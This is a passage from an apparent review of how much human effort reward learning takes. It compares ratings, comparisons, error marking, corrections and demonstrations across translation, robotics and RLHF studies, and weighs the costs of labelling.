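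Raters found it easier to compare translations than to rate them on a five-point scale, but their comparisons were less reliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they scored comparisons 5.69 for ease and five-point ratings 4.8, where 10 means very easy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that agreement between raters was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had removed inconsistent raters from one set of answers and translations that caused disagreement from the other. Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* reports that the ratings also trained a better reward model, and that ratings of only 800 translations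 were enough to improve a translation program.

Kreutzer and colleagues compared marking errors with correcting them. Ten people, most of them translation students, marked the wrong words in 100 machine-translated sentences and rewrote another 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The researchers then trained a translation program on each kind of feedback and measured the results in BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a reference:

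| Training data | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original program's | 23.9 |
| All the marked sentences | 24.6 |
| All the corrected sentences | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences, for about the same effort as the marking | 24.1 |

Marking therefore achieved more for the same effort, even though people agreed less about which words to mark than about which to correct. The improvements were small. Marking took a fifth of the time and about a twentieth as many clicks and keystrokes per character, so *Correct Me If You Can* exaggerates when its conclusion claims a saving of "several orders of magnitude". Six of the ten people still said they generally preferred correcting, partly because they couldn't mark a missing word.

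Demonstrations and comparisons are harder to rank, because the ranking depends heavily on the teacher. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked seven people for 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons each in a small grid world. They made the controls slippery, which made demonstrating difficult, but people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. The program inferred rewards more accurately when it estimated β, the reliability of the teacher's choices, separately for each kind of feedback. This helped especially when the program could choose which kind to request.

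Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a teacher slips and picks an option worth 2 points less than the best one. With β at 1, the choice formula makes this option 0.14 times as likely as the best one. With β at 5, it is 0.00005 times as likely, so a single slip could lead the program to rule out the true reward function. An unreliable teacher can convey more through comparisons than through demonstrations, because the program can offer two informative options, while a careless demonstration may reveal very little. Ghosal and colleagues did not count the time or mental effort each answer took.

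Jeon and colleagues' tests favoured starting with demonstrations when a robot uses both kinds of feedback. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, under its model of the teacher, this order gives at least as much information as the reverse.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) developed this combination further. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry coffee, keeping the coffee away from a laptop but paying little attention to its distance from people. The program detects that this distance was neglected, requests comparisons about it and explains what to look for. Twelve people tested the method with ten comparisons per task. Explanations and better-chosen questions each improved the learned reward, and the explanations also reduced the workload people reported.

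Merker and colleagues then compared these results with those of 12 other people who had given demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand. Comparisons were much less physically demanding, with a score of 3.8 on the NASA TLX questionnaire against 31.7 for demonstrations. Without that item, the workload score was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore offers no good evidence that comparisons are less mentally tiring, though it was too small to rule this out.

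### Is the effort already modest?

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2017 that asking people fewer questions would bring diminishing returns. The Atari labels cost $36 and the computing cost $25, so halving the number of labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total.

Other narrow tasks, including TAMER's Tetris, support this view. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which used comparisons to personalise vibration signals, people made 40 comparisons in just under 13 minutes on average and reported an acceptable workload. HIL-SERL's hours of supervision may also be worthwhile for a factory robot that will repeat one job for months. Collecting the data for InstructGPT cost only a fraction of what building GPT-3 had cost.

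Hejna and Sadigh, however, think it unreasonable to ask anyone for thousands of answers, and regard about a hundred as manageable. Much of this disagreement depends on who the teacher is. A company can divide 5,500 comparisons among contractors, but the owner of a household robot would have to answer them alone. If the robot had to learn 50 chores from scratch with 5,500 answers each, its owner would spend 229 to 382 hours answering.

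The 2017 calculation also changes when each label costs more. At the 2026 price of $1 or more for a judgment of written answers, 5,000 labels would cost at least $5,000. Computing prices have also changed, so designers can no longer use the old ratio of labour to computing costs to decide which to economise on.

The argument is weakest for rare dangers. Saunders and colleagues' assumptions imply that preventing one kind of accident in Montezuma's Revenge, walking off ledges, would take about 2,800 hours of oversight. That would cost about $20,000 at the minimum wage used in the 2017 calculation.
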